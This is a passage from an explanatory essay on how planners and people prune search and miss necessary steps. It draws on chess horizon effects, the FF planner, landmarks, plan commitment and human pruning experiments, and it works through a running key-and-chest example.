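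Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive version, the program takes a gain too early because a better form of it lies beyond the search limit. In one position, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. A three-ply search finds that advancing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight to stop it. White could instead make two quiet bishop moves that Black cannot prevent, and the pawn would then become a queen without Black being able to trade the knight for it. The bishop moves are instrumental steps whose payoff lies beyond the limit, so the program settles for the knight, much as the agent in the key example settles for the coin.

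A program may also treat a gain as secure when it is not. In another of Berliner's positions, White wants to put a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply program first exchanges pawns and rooks, so that the knight reaches the square on the last ply of the search, one ply before Black's pawn drives it away. By the time the search reaches that pawn move, the program has already made an exchange it cannot take back.

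Looking further ahead helps only if the extra steps reach the event that matters. Some programs examined their preferred line for another two ply before accepting it. This exposed a threat the opponent could carry out in one move, but not one that took two. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon was not an adequate solution. In the key example, a four-step search finds the chest, but the agent would miss it again if the walk to the door took one more action.

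### Searching again after each action

An agent that searches again after each action, as Dearden and Boutilier's does, starts each new search one step further on, so it can reach something that was just out of range before. If an agent with a three-step limit already holds the key, the chest is three steps away. Going for the chest then scores 7 and the coin scores 1, so the agent gets the chest.

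In the original key example, searching again doesn't help because taking the coin ends the task. If the agent could instead take the coin and continue, the chest would still be four steps away, and the next search would score the key plan at −3 again. Replanning therefore helps only if a good plan is still available after the mistake and the next search can find it.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes dead ends as a well-known problem for replanning and for most other methods that act before they have a complete solution. The paper's guarantees cover only problems without dead ends. But the absence of dead ends does not ensure success if the agent cannot observe everything. Suppose the agent's only action flips a hidden switch, and it has to be sure that the switch is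 on. The switch is never more than one flip from being on, but the agent will never know when it is.

Replanning can make up for a lot of bad luck when there are no dead ends. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) presents a robot planner that replans after every action. Without dead ends, the robot reaches its goal with probability 1 if its actions always have some chance of working and each new plan preserves some of the progress already made. If new plans don't preserve progress, the robot might move into position to pick up an object, then adopt a plan that starts by moving somewhere else. Each plan may be reasonable on its own, but a robot that keeps switching between them may never pick anything up.

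This guarantee doesn't cover how efficiently the agent reaches its goal. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The table is on the way to the desk, so the best plan is to check it in passing. An earlier planner, FF-Replan, generally assumes that the most likely outcome will happen and replans only if it doesn't. It sends the robot straight to the desk and, if the cup isn't there, back to the kitchen. The robot eventually finds the cup, but only after a return trip that a brief stop at the table would have avoided.

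Replanning can also repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Wang and colleagues construct a problem for an agent that looks k steps ahead and ignores everything later. The agent comes to a series of forks. At each fork, one path pays a reward R after k + 1 steps and the other pays nothing, and both lead to the next fork. The two paths look equally good over k steps, and a misleading score breaks the tie in favour of the worthless one. The agent can choose afresh at every fork, and no choice prevents it from reaching later rewards, yet it misses all of them. Over a task of H steps, it loses

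R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. An agent that looks three steps ahead misses 10 rewards in a task of 41 steps and 20 in a task of 81. This is a worst case, since an agent that broke ties at random would get about half of the rewards.

The same paper measures how often language models recover from their first wrong step. The models answered questions by moving from one fact to another in a database, and a correct path always existed. Models that chose one step at a time recovered in 5.4 per cent of cases. Beam search raised this to 11.4 per cent and a short lookahead to 22.4 per cent. Even the best method tried, which simulated several possible futures and replanned after every step, recovered in only 29.7 per cent.

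All of this assumes that the world does not change while the agent plans. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) tests route-finding in changing surroundings, where a plan may expire before the agent can start on it. Planning took only milliseconds, but on three test maps it still took longer than the plan stayed valid in 0.6, 10.8 and 11.1 per cent of cases. The agent then has to plan again at once, and it may never leave its starting point.

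### Options that conflict with an existing plan

Searching again does not help an agent find an option that it excludes every time. For example, an agent committed to fetching its own key can replan after every action and still compare only ways of fetching it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that a resource-limited agent should still let its existing plans restrict what it considers. Deliberation takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. If the agent kept reconsidering all its plans, they would not save it any deliberation.

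In their design, such an agent finds options by looking for ways to complete the plans it has already adopted and by noticing opportunities and threats as its surroundings change. A compatibility filter then discards options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent compares the rest. The filter saves effort only if it needs much less computation than a full comparison, so it may have to be crude. For example, it could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter will sometimes let through options that conflict with a plan and block compatible ones.

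The filter also excludes more when plans are more specific. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, because a credit card would do. An agent that has decided only to get through the locked door can consider both keys, but if it has decided to use its own key, the filter will exclude the replacement.

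The filter stops excluding the replacement once the agent learns that its own key is gone. The agent has to give up its plan to fetch that key, so the replacement no longer conflicts with anything. Its larger plan to get the chest remains, so it looks for another way through the door. The commitment causes an error only while fetching the original key still seems possible.

An override mechanism runs alongside the filter and sets the conditions under which the agent will reconsider a plan. If a conflicting option meets one of these conditions, the agent compares it with the original plan and may still keep that plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in this way and bold when it carries on without reconsidering.

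They illustrate both with a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty display, plans to replace its picture tube, and brings a new one. In one case, it arrives to find that someone has merely turned the contrast down. Rosie reconsiders and turns the contrast up. This saves an expensive part, so caution is worthwhile. In another case, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie works through a complicated comparison and finds that repair is slightly better, but the gain is worth less than the time the comparison took. In a third, the old tube is repairable but likely to break down again soon. Rosie reconsiders but keeps to its plan, so the effort is wasted.

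In the cases of boldness, Rosie arrives with its new tube, finds a spare of a slightly different kind already there, and uses the one it brought without comparing them. If its own tube is better, Rosie loses nothing and saves some time. If the spare is slightly better and the comparison would have been easy, the filter makes Rosie miss a worthwhile improvement. But if comparing the two would have kept Rosie from important work, it was right to carry on.

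In this last case, Rosie knowingly passes over an available option that it would have preferred if it had compared the two. Bratman and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against a well-designed agent, because comparing the tubes and then switching would have been worse overall than going ahead. Rosie has still made a small error by the regret formula, which includes the difference between the tubes but not the effort of comparing them.

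The paper also defends the filter even when it causes a real loss. An agent cannot avoid all such losses, because it would have to know the result of a comparison before deciding whether to make it. If it knew that, it could adopt the better option without making the comparison. A designer can make the agent miss fewer improvements by making it more willing to reconsider, but it will then waste more time on comparisons that change nothing. The paper argues this from the design and the examples, without an experiment to show how often either error would occur.

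A designer can set the override conditions according to what is usually at stake. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever it might be able to avoid using one, but if different tubes are nearly equivalent, it should not reconsider which one to use. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust these conditions itself, reconsidering less often if it notices many fruitless comparisons and more often if it notices many missed opportunities.

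In the example with the key, such a condition can be calculated exactly. If fetching the original key takes f actions, that plan is worth 7 − f and buying a replacement is worth 3, so switching gains f − 4. If comparing the two plans reduces the payoff by c, the agent should reconsider only when f is greater than 4 + c. When c is 2, the key must be more than six actions away, so the agent that takes five actions to fetch its own key is right not to consider buying another.

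## Keeping necessary steps in the search

Reconsidering a plan helps an agent only if it already has another option to consider. A planner also needs a way to find a useful step without examining every plan.

### Working backwards from the goal

In 1957, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, a program intended to solve any problem that someone could state precisely enough. It used means-ends analysis, which meant finding a difference between the present state and the goal, then picking an action that would remove it. If the program could not take that action yet, it made the missing precondition its next goal.

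In the key example, the agent works backwards from the chest it wants. Taking the chest requires an open door, and unlocking the door requires being at the door with a key, which the agent can pick up or buy. So far the agent has considered five actions. If ten actions were available at each state, a forward search would have to examine 10,000 four-step sequences. The backward search works even if the reward comes late or the key lies in the wrong direction. If the original key is missing, the agent still finds the replacement, because it was looking for any key that opens the door. The method only finds ways to reach the chest, so the agent still has to compare their totals with the coin's.

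The method can fail when subgoals interfere with each other. The classic case is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle about three blocks described by the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table. The agent can move one block at a time, and its goal is to have A on B and B on C. If it starts with A on B, it moves C aside and puts A on B, but then has to remove A to put B on C. If it starts with B on C, it leaves A buried under both. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The first and last moves serve one subgoal and the middle move serves the other, so a planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next cannot find this solution.

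Keys can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the chest is behind two doors with different locks. The agent can't collect both keys first, so it must unlock one door before fetching the key to the next.

In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) deal with this by ordering the subgoals in advance. They define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. In the key example, having a key is a landmark, but having the original key is not, because a replacement would also work. Their program puts one landmark before another if the opposite order would force the planner to undo its work. For Sussman's blocks, this means clearing A, then putting B on C, then putting A on B. The program gives an ordinary planner the earliest landmarks as small goals, then the later ones. Deciding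 whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, so the program uses a quick approximation that can miss some landmarks.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on Grid, a standard problem in which a robot moves keys around a grid with locked squares and can hold only one key at a time. On the 20 largest problems, which had 24 keys and 24 locks, an early version of a planner called FF solved none within five minutes on its own and 90 per cent with landmarks. In the card game Freecell with 12 cards in each suit, landmarks reduced the share of games that the same planner solved from 85 to 65 per cent, apparently because it headed straight for the next landmark and got stuck where it could not move any card. Landmarks often made plans longer too, so a planner can keep every necessary step and still miss the best plan. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) applies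 landmarks to planners that sample possible futures.

### Solving an easier problem first

FF, short for Fast-Forward, outperformed the other fully automatic planners at an international competition in 2000. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) explain in *The FF Planning System* that, at each state, FF solves an easier version of the problem and uses the solution to guide its search of the real one.

In the easier version, actions never undo anything. An agent that walks away from the key still counts as standing beside it, and an agent that spends its money still has it. Preconditions still apply, so the agent cannot unlock the door without a key.

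FF lists the facts that are true now, adds every fact the available actions could make true, and repeats this until the goal appears. In the example with the key, the agent could have the key or be at the door after one round, the door could be unlocked after two, and the agent could have the chest after three. FF then works back from the chest, choosing an action to supply each fact it needs. These actions form a relaxed plan, which here is to pick up the key, walk to the door, unlock it and take the chest. Because nothing is undone in the easier problem, FF never has to reverse a choice, and it finds a relaxed plan quickly even in large problems.

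FF estimates the distance to the goal by counting the actions in the relaxed plan, here 4. After the agent picks up the key, the estimate falls to 3. If the agent walks to the door without a key and cannot buy one, the estimate stays at 4, because the agent has to go back for the key. Picking up the key therefore counts as progress even if it takes the agent further from the chest. An earlier planner, HSP, estimated the distance to each goal separately and added the results. If one key opened two boxes, HSP would count the key twice and estimate four actions instead of three.

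FF searches outwards from its current state until it finds a state with a lower estimate, goes there, and starts again. Hoffmann and Nebel call this enforced hill-climbing. Berliner's chess program got stuck when every move lowered its score, but FF can search past such a point. However, FF never takes back a step it has added to the plan, so it can reach a dead end.

During this search, FF considers only what Hoffmann and Nebel call helpful actions. An available action is helpful if it would supply at least one of the facts that the relaxed plan needs after the first round. In the key example, those facts are having a key and being at the door, so picking up the key, buying a replacement and walking to the door are all helpful, but picking up anything else in the room is not. On one scheduling problem, the 637 states FF visited had a total of 523,030 possible next states, and helpful actions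 led to only 7,663 of these.

FF looks for a short plan rather than the best one. Picking up the key and buying a new one are both single actions, so its plan may include buying a replacement even when the original is nearby.

### When helpful actions leave out the solution

Limiting the search to helpful actions is risky. Hoffmann and Nebel prove this with an abstract example, which we can picture as two lamps that must both be on. Lamp B is already on. One quick switch turns on lamp A but turns off B, and another does the reverse. Each lamp can also be turned on without affecting the other, but only after the agent connects its wire. The correct plan is to connect A's wire and then turn on A.

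In the easier problem, A's quick switch solves everything in one step, because FF ignores that the switch also turns off B. Connecting the wire supplies nothing this relaxed plan needs, so FF leaves it out. When FF presses A's switch, B goes off, and the only helpful actions are still the two quick switches, so the search can only alternate between the two lamps. FF has discarded every solution, although the agent could connect the wire at any time.

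When enforced hill-climbing fails, FF starts again from the beginning with best-first search, which considers every action and always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Given enough time and memory, it will find a plan if there is one. Hoffmann and Nebel also describe a safer definition of helpful actions that always includes the first step of every shortest plan. On all their test problems without conditional effects, this definition included every available action, so it pruned nothing.

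To find out how much each part of FF contributed, they ran it on 939 problems of 20 kinds with different parts switched on or off. They left out the best-first search and stopped each run after 150 seconds, counting unsolved problems as taking 150 seconds. With the rest of FF's basic method in place, considering only helpful actions made the planner significantly faster on 15 kinds of problem and significantly slower on two. The table gives average times for five of the kinds.

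| Kind of problem | Every action | Helpful actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Grid (keys and locks) | 99.2 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Logistics (moving packages) | 111.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Schedule (assigning work to machines) | 141.4 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
| Bulldozer | 15.7 seconds | 141.0 seconds |
| Briefcaseworld | 116.2 seconds | 150.0 seconds |

The planner averaged 150 seconds on the Briefcaseworld problems, which means it solved none of them. In Briefcaseworld, the agent moves objects in a briefcase, and everything inside travels with it. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, gives a simple case. Ten objects are in the briefcase and already where they should be, but the briefcase belongs somewhere else. The agent needs eleven actions, because it must take out all ten objects before moving the briefcase. FF's estimate is 1, because in the easier problem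 the objects stay where they were even when the briefcase moves. Taking an object out never looks useful, so it is never a helpful action. The complete planner, which can fall back on best-first search, solved Briefcaseworld problems with 11 objects in less than a second.

Hoffmann also examined 30 kinds of test problem to see why ignoring what actions undo works so well. He proved that enforced hill-climbing would solve 12 of them in polynomial time if it always had the shortest relaxed plan, though finding that plan is NP-hard. Grid is not one of the 12. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key from the far end of a corridor and bring it back. Each step towards the key shortens the way there but lengthens the way back, so the estimate doesn't improve until the robot picks up the key, and FF must search the whole stretch without guidance.

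Ignoring what actions undo can also hide the need for supplies. If an agent has enough money for one key but needs two, the relaxed plan buys both with the same money and includes no step to earn more. *SAPA* (2011), a paper on a planner for problems with deadlines and limited resources, proposes a correction. The planner adds up what the relaxed plan uses and produces, then works out how many extra supply actions would cover the shortfall. If a trip needs 10 units of fuel, the tank holds 4 and each refuelling stop adds at most 3, the planner adds two stops to its estimate. The correction works only for resources that actions add to or subtract from in a simple way.

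### Choosing subgoals that make planning easier

Landmarks are steps that every plan must include. An agent can also choose an unnecessary subgoal because it makes planning easier. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of walking from work to the post office. Someone who rarely makes this trip might first go to a familiar café, because the rest of the route is easier to work out from there.

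In their model, the value of going to a subgoal depends on both the length of the route and the computation needed to find it:

value = −(expected length of the route) − (expected computation)

An agent adds up these values along each sequence of subgoals and chooses the one with the highest total. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 100 units of computation to find, while the route through the café takes 12 steps and 40 units. The totals are −110 and −52, so the agent should go through the café, even though that route is longer. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average value over all the trips the agent might have to make.

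The best subgoals depend on how the agent searches. On a small grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for an agent that wandered at random, because such an agent often reaches the goal without passing the halfway point.

Correa and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of other theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. They then tested the model on people, using 30 of these networks. Each participant learned one network by making trips through it, seeing only the connections from their current location. Participants then said which places they would use as subgoals on ten trips, and which single place they would choose for instant teleportation. The analysis included 806 people, after excluding those who took very inefficient routes.

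Among the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the best fit was a version of the model that searches to gradually increasing depths. A simple rule fitted even better. It favours places with high betweenness centrality, meaning that they lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. Since the rule and the model usually make similar predictions, Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like the rule as a shortcut. People may well need a shortcut, because finding the best subgoals by checking every possibility takes more computation than solving the original task.

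The evidence for this comes mostly from what people said rather than how they planned. When participants had earlier made the same trip by one of several equally short routes, 75.4 per cent of their routes passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically reliable but small. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the study is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use them.

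A subgoal that is useful on average may not be the one an agent needs for its current task. A door that everyone passes through would score highly, but a key to one rarely used cupboard, kept in a side room, would not. An agent that chose its subgoals by average usefulness could easily overlook the key when it needed to open that cupboard.

### Valuing states that keep options open

A short-sighted planner might still collect the key if it valued having options. Keys, money and fuel are useful for many purposes, so an agent that cannot work out what it will need later may benefit from collecting them anyway. Shannon's chess formula included the value of options to a small extent by adding points for mobility.

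The argument applies to an agent that values later rewards but cannot search far enough ahead to find them. An agent that discounts later rewards heavily is a different case. If next week's rewards are worth almost nothing to it now, it has little reason to fetch a key it will use next week.

Suppose the agent in the key example looks three steps ahead, and its evaluation function adds 5 for every lock it has a key to. Picking up the key, walking to the door and unlocking it now scores −3 + 5 = 2, which beats the coin's 1. The agent therefore fetches the key, even though its search has not reached the chest. On its next search, the chest is within three steps, and the agent heads for it.

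A bonus of 5 is too small if the original key is missing. The first three steps of the replacement plan then score −6 + 5 = −1, so the agent takes the coin. It would buy the replacement only if the bonus were above 7.

But a large bonus creates a different problem, because it is the same whatever is behind the lock. Suppose the keys to two empty cupboards also lie nearby, and the bonus is still 5. Once the agent has all three keys, walking around for three steps scores −3 + 15 = 12. Taking the chest scores only 7, because it ends the task and the keys are then worth nothing, so the agent will never take it. To avoid this, the evaluation function would have to estimate what each key is likely to lead to, which is the information the short-sighted agent lacked.

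### Making shortcuts from constraints

FF's method of ignoring some restrictions and solving the easier problem is also useful outside formal planning. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that this is how people can plan for goals they have never had before. He contrasts it with "babble and prune", generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones.

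His example is a trip to buy groceries. There are a dozen shops, so the choice of shop can wait, but free time is scarce. The planner therefore ignores everything else and looks for a gap in the calendar. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a gap late in the day. The planner then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Each step rules out many plans without examining them individually.

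The same rule helps with many other goals. Someone who is short of time can start with the calendar whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. In johnswentworth's view, such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal, because the same few constraints tend to limit everything an agent does there. A planner can also use the same search method on parts of a problem, such as the Los Angeles to Sacramento leg of a route to Seattle.

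He then argues that trained AI systems are likely to develop this kind of search, because training favours compact solutions and one general method takes up less room than many specialised ones. In the comments on the post, Ivan Vendrov agreed that general ways of making shortcuts were a strong reason to expect such search, but he rejected the argument from compactness because he thought training favours small numerical weights rather than short descriptions. If large models were really compact solutions, it should be possible to shrink them 10 to 100 times, but he believed that performance fell sharply once they were shrunk by more than about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two might already be substantial, and that small weights and short descriptions might be closely related.

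Other commenters questioned what the post meant by search. Oliver Sourbut thought the definition was too broad, because it seemed to include a formula that produces an answer without weighing alternatives. Leon Lang asked whether babbling had only moved to a lower level, since a computer that lists the open shops still has to go through a database. johnswentworth answered that trying possibilities is fine in a small problem, and that most of the work lies in breaking a big problem into small ones.

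Lang also pointed out that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because the planner has to know which restrictions to ignore. This seems the most important objection for an agent that might miss a necessary step, since any simplification can hide the steps that deal with whatever it leaves out. One of johnswentworth's own examples is to ignore the walls of a maze and use the straight-line distance to the exit. In the key example, ignoring the walls also means ignoring the locked door, which removes the reason to fetch a key, so the beam search ranked by distance lost the key plan. FF ignores what actions undo but keeps the door locked, so it finds the key. However, the same simplification makes it overlook the need to empty the briefcase.

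The table shows which methods can protect a necessary step from each kind of cut. They all take extra computation, which may not be worth it.

| Cut | Method that can help | Why it helps | When it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | Working backwards, landmarks or other subgoals | The agent can aim for the key before the chest is within reach | The subgoals interfere, or the key is not among them |
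| Depth limit | Valuing open options | Having the key scores well before its use is in view | The bonus is too small, or useless keys earn it too |
| Beam search | Distance estimates from a relaxed plan | Fetching the key counts as progress | The difficulty lies in something that actions undo |
| Loss cut-off | Valuing open options | The bonus offsets the price of a replacement, if the agent counts it before applying the limit | The price is higher than the limit and the bonus together |
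| Filtering actions | Helpful actions, with an unpruned search to fall back on | The filter keeps actions that supply a missing precondition | The relaxed plan hides the step, and the second search runs out of time |
| Sampling | Working backwards | The agent samples only from actions that lead towards the goal | Many such actions remain, and few combinations work |
| Commitment to an earlier plan | Working backwards from the locked door | The agent looks for any key that fits | It never reconsiders how to get through the door |

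## Testing for pruning errors in people

Psychologists have to infer people's pruning from what those people choose or look at, whereas a programmer can read a planner's code to see which branches it cuts. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* points out that many ways of planning lead to the same final choice, and that people's own accounts of their thinking can be incomplete or wrong.

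### Telling an unexamined branch from a rejected one

Suppose the original key is missing and a person takes the coin instead of paying 4 for a replacement. They may have stopped thinking about the purchase when they saw the price, or they may have thought ahead to the chest but hate spending money so much that a cost of 4 feels like 10. In the second case, the replacement plan is worth 10 − 10 − 3 = −3 to them, so they prefer the coin.

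An experimenter can separate these explanations by putting more in the chest. If it holds 20, the plan is worth 7 to the person who hates spending, so they will now buy the key. The person whose search stops at the price will still take the coin, because changing what lies at the end of a branch can affect a person's choice only if they look that far. The other approach is to hide the payoffs and record which ones people uncover before they choose.

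### Planning past a large loss

In the best-known experiment on human pruning, *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) inferred what people examined from their choices. They asked 46 volunteers to move between six numbered boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two other boxes, always the same ones, and every move won or lost money. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, but moving from box 1 to box 2 won 140 pence. Three moves (2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 5 to 1) brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group.

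Participants first practised until they could reach a given box in nine trials out of ten. They then played 24 rounds to learn the payoffs and another 24 that counted towards the analysis. Each round started in a random box and lasted two to eight moves, and the aim was to earn as much as possible. An eight-move round has 256 (2⁸) possible sequences. In half the rounds, participants had to enter the last two to four moves together, without seeing the results in between.

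The groups differed in how much participants gave up by avoiding a large loss. Starting from box 3 with three moves, a participant could go through boxes 6 and 1 to box 2, taking the large loss first and the large gain last. The best alternative went through boxes 4 and 2 and back to box 3, for a total of −20.

| Large loss | People | Total through the loss | Best total avoiding it | Cost of avoiding it |
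|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 15 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | 16 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | 15 | 50 | −20 | 70 |

In the 140 group, an equally good sequence without a large loss was always available, so pruning didn't leave people with a worse sequence. If people pruned only when it was harmless, the other two groups should have pruned less.

People sometimes accepted large losses. When participants in the 70 group had three moves starting from box 3, they usually took the loss and collected the gain. But they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round. In rounds of four or five moves, participants were more likely to find the best sequence if its large loss came in the first half.

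### Two probabilities of stopping

To test whether people had stopped searching when they reached the loss, Huys and colleagues compared several models of how they planned. In the simplest model, the planner examines every sequence of moves to the end and usually picks the best. This model correctly predicted 77 per cent of choices. In the next, the planner has a fixed probability of stopping after each move and counts everything beyond that point as zero.

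The pruning model has two such probabilities. The specific pruning parameter is the probability of stopping after a large loss, and the general one applies after every other move. The value of a move is then

value = payoff of the move + (1 − probability of stopping) × value of the best next move

Suppose a participant in the 100 group is in box 3 with three moves left and stops searching with probability 0.1 after any move. The sequence through the loss is worth −100 − 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 140 = −4.6, and the alternative is worth −18.2, so the participant takes the loss. If the probability of stopping after a large loss rises to 0.5, the value of the sequence through the loss falls to −47 and the participant avoids it. The higher stopping probability acts as the loss cut-off from the key example, but only some of the time.

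The model with two probabilities explained the choices better than the model with one, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Specific pruning was higher than general pruning in 40 of the 46 participants. Fitting the three groups separately did not improve the model, so there was no sign that people pruned less when pruning hurt their results more. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

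The best model also included a learned attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards. Moving from box 6 to box 1 costs 20 pence but gives access to the 140-pence reward, and participants made this move more than 90 per cent of the time when they had at least two moves left. With one move left, they could no longer collect that reward and would have done better to go to box 3 and win 20 pence. They still went to box 1 about 40 per cent of the time. With this attraction added, the model predicted 91 per cent of choices.

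### Pruning or dislike of losses

A strong dislike of losses can look like pruning. Huys and colleagues give the example of a sequence that loses 20, loses 100 and then wins 140, for a total of 20. A person who stops at the large loss values the sequence at −120, and so does a person who examines the whole sequence but treats the loss of 100 as a loss of 240.

The two explanations make different predictions for other sequences, because only the second person considers what follows the loss. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that could give each gain and loss its own weight. Participants seemed to weigh the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain. But a model with these weights and no pruning fitted poorly. Adding pruning improved its fit, and adding the weights to the best pruning model did not help.

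This is good evidence that people gave too little weight to what came after a large loss, but weaker evidence that they never looked. In the formula, a planner who stops at the loss half the time gives the later payoffs half their weight on average. A planner who always looks past the loss but counts everything beyond it at half value would get the same result, so in this model the two cannot be distinguished by their choices alone.

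### Mood and a later replication

Huys and colleagues also found more specific pruning in participants who scored higher on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The scores accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in specific pruning when the analysis gave more weight to people whose pruning the model could estimate precisely. All the participants were healthy, with an average score of only 3.7 out of 63. Huys and colleagues had expected a similar link with neuroticism, a personality trait associated with depression, but did not find one.

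Later evidence has not supported the link with mood. In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) gave the task to 30 unmedicated people with depression and 31 healthy people. They expected the depressed group to prune less, on the theory that depression weakens a reflex that normally keeps people from dwelling on bad outcomes. The groups did not differ in specific pruning, and the data were nearly four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Within the depressed group, pruning was unrelated to symptom severity (correlation 0.07). Their depression was mild or moderate, so the result may not apply to severe cases.

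Pruning itself replicated, as both groups were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. However, Faulkner and colleagues used only the 140-pence loss, so their experiment confirms that people prune but not that they keep pruning when it costs them money.

In the best model, the large gain carried about three times as much weight as the large loss, whereas in 2012 the loss had carried more. Including pruning in the model made participants look less sensitive to losses and more sensitive to gains. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not cleanly separate pruning from a taste for risk, and suggest combining it with an independent measure of risk-taking.

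### Splitting plans and reusing the pieces

People also save effort by dividing a long plan into shorter ones. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), Huys, Lally and colleagues used the six boxes again, with a large loss of 70 and rounds of three to five moves. A five-move round has 32 sequences, but a person who plans three moves and then two has to compare only 8 sequences and then 4.

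People who save effort by planning a sequence in parts can miss the best plan. Suppose a person in box 3 has three moves and plans the first two separately. The best two moves lead through box 4 to box 2, for a total of 0, and the best third move then loses 20. The sequence through boxes 6 and 1 would have earned 50 in total, but the person rejects it because it stands at −90 after two moves. A depth limit causes the same mistake in the key example.

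Participants mostly avoided this problem by ending a piece of the plan with the 140-pence gain. The way they divided the task saved almost as much computation as possible. They also remembered and reused sequences, a strategy called memoization, and different people came to favour different sequences. Within each piece, they still tended to stop at large losses.

In a commentary, Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, work through a round of five moves from box 5. The best sequence is 5-1-2-5-1-2, which takes the large loss three times and the large gain twice:

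−70 + 140 − 70 − 70 + 140 = 70

Participants most often chose a different sequence, worth 60. It was the second best of the 32, so their regret was only 10. Pruning would explain the choice, because the best sequence begins with a large loss. Splitting the plan would also explain it, because participants had earned more by the time they first reached the 140 pence than they would have with the best sequence. Impulsively heading for the reward would not explain it, because the best sequence begins with the shortest way to the 140 pence.

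The large gain made it easy to see a good place to divide the plan. Some steps, such as picking up a key, offer no such cue, and Daniel and colleagues question whether people would divide a task as efficiently without one.

### Recording what people examine

Mouselab, a method from research on consumer choices, lets researchers see part of a person's search. Someone choosing a flat, for example, sees a table with the rents and sizes hidden and clicks on each one to reveal it. Psychologists have adapted this method to study planning in a task called Mouselab-MDP. The participant moves a cartoon spider through a web, where each spot has a hidden gain or loss. Clicking on a spot reveals its payoff, followed by a three-second delay. Participants can stop clicking and move the spider whenever they like.

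In the first of four online experiments, 95 people planned routes of three moves. Each stop was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, and participants clicked on stops to reveal their values, in the order a route would reach them. The researchers calculated the best search for different costs per click, counting both the route's payoff and the cost of the clicks. On average, participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the best search with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking.

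Most clicks (81.5 per cent) extended a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. The best search also mostly extended such routes, although it explored others more when clicks were cheap. The best-search model most closely matched 45 participants, a simpler rule of extending the most promising route matched 41, and other models matched the remaining 9.

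The second experiment tested whether people search differently depending on where large payoffs can occur. Its 298 participants could explore four separate paths of five stops each. One group could find large payoffs only at the first stop on each path, and tended to check the first stop on several paths. A second group could find them only at the last stop, and tended to follow one path to its end. A third group could find them at any stop, and usually continued along a path if its first stop was good and switched if it was bad.

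In the third experiment, 291 people could reveal stops in any order. When the largest payoffs were at the end, they usually looked there first, as an agent might work backwards from the chest. When payoffs were equally large everywhere, they preferred to start near the spider and work forwards, and 92.4 per cent of their clicks followed the order of travel, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best search. This habit did little harm, because a search that only worked forwards earned almost as much as the best one.

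In the last experiment, 93 people had to plan cheap road trips by typing city names to see hotel prices. They also worked mostly forwards, but were more likely to look up a distant city first when the information was more useful.

### Do the findings conflict?

These searches look efficient, but participants in the six-box task seemed to repeatedly make a mistake that reduced their payoffs. Part of the explanation is that efficient searches also prune. In the first clicking experiment, the payoffs at different stops were unrelated, so a path that began with −10 had an expected total of −10. Abandoning it saved clicks and rarely meant missing the best route. In the six-box task, participants could learn that the largest gain often came just after a large loss, so stopping at the loss was a worse policy.

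None of the clicking experiments put a dependable large gain behind a large loss. When the second experiment placed the largest payoffs at the end of each path, the earlier stops were worth only 1 or −1, and people looked past these small losses. The experiments therefore did not test the situation in which Huys and colleagues found that pruning made people's choices worse.

The six-box task also demanded more memory. Participants had to remember where each button led and which payoff it brought, with only plus and minus signs on the screen as reminders. In the clicking tasks, the screen showed the routes and the payoffs that participants had revealed. A person who searches well with this help might still rely on a crude rule without it.

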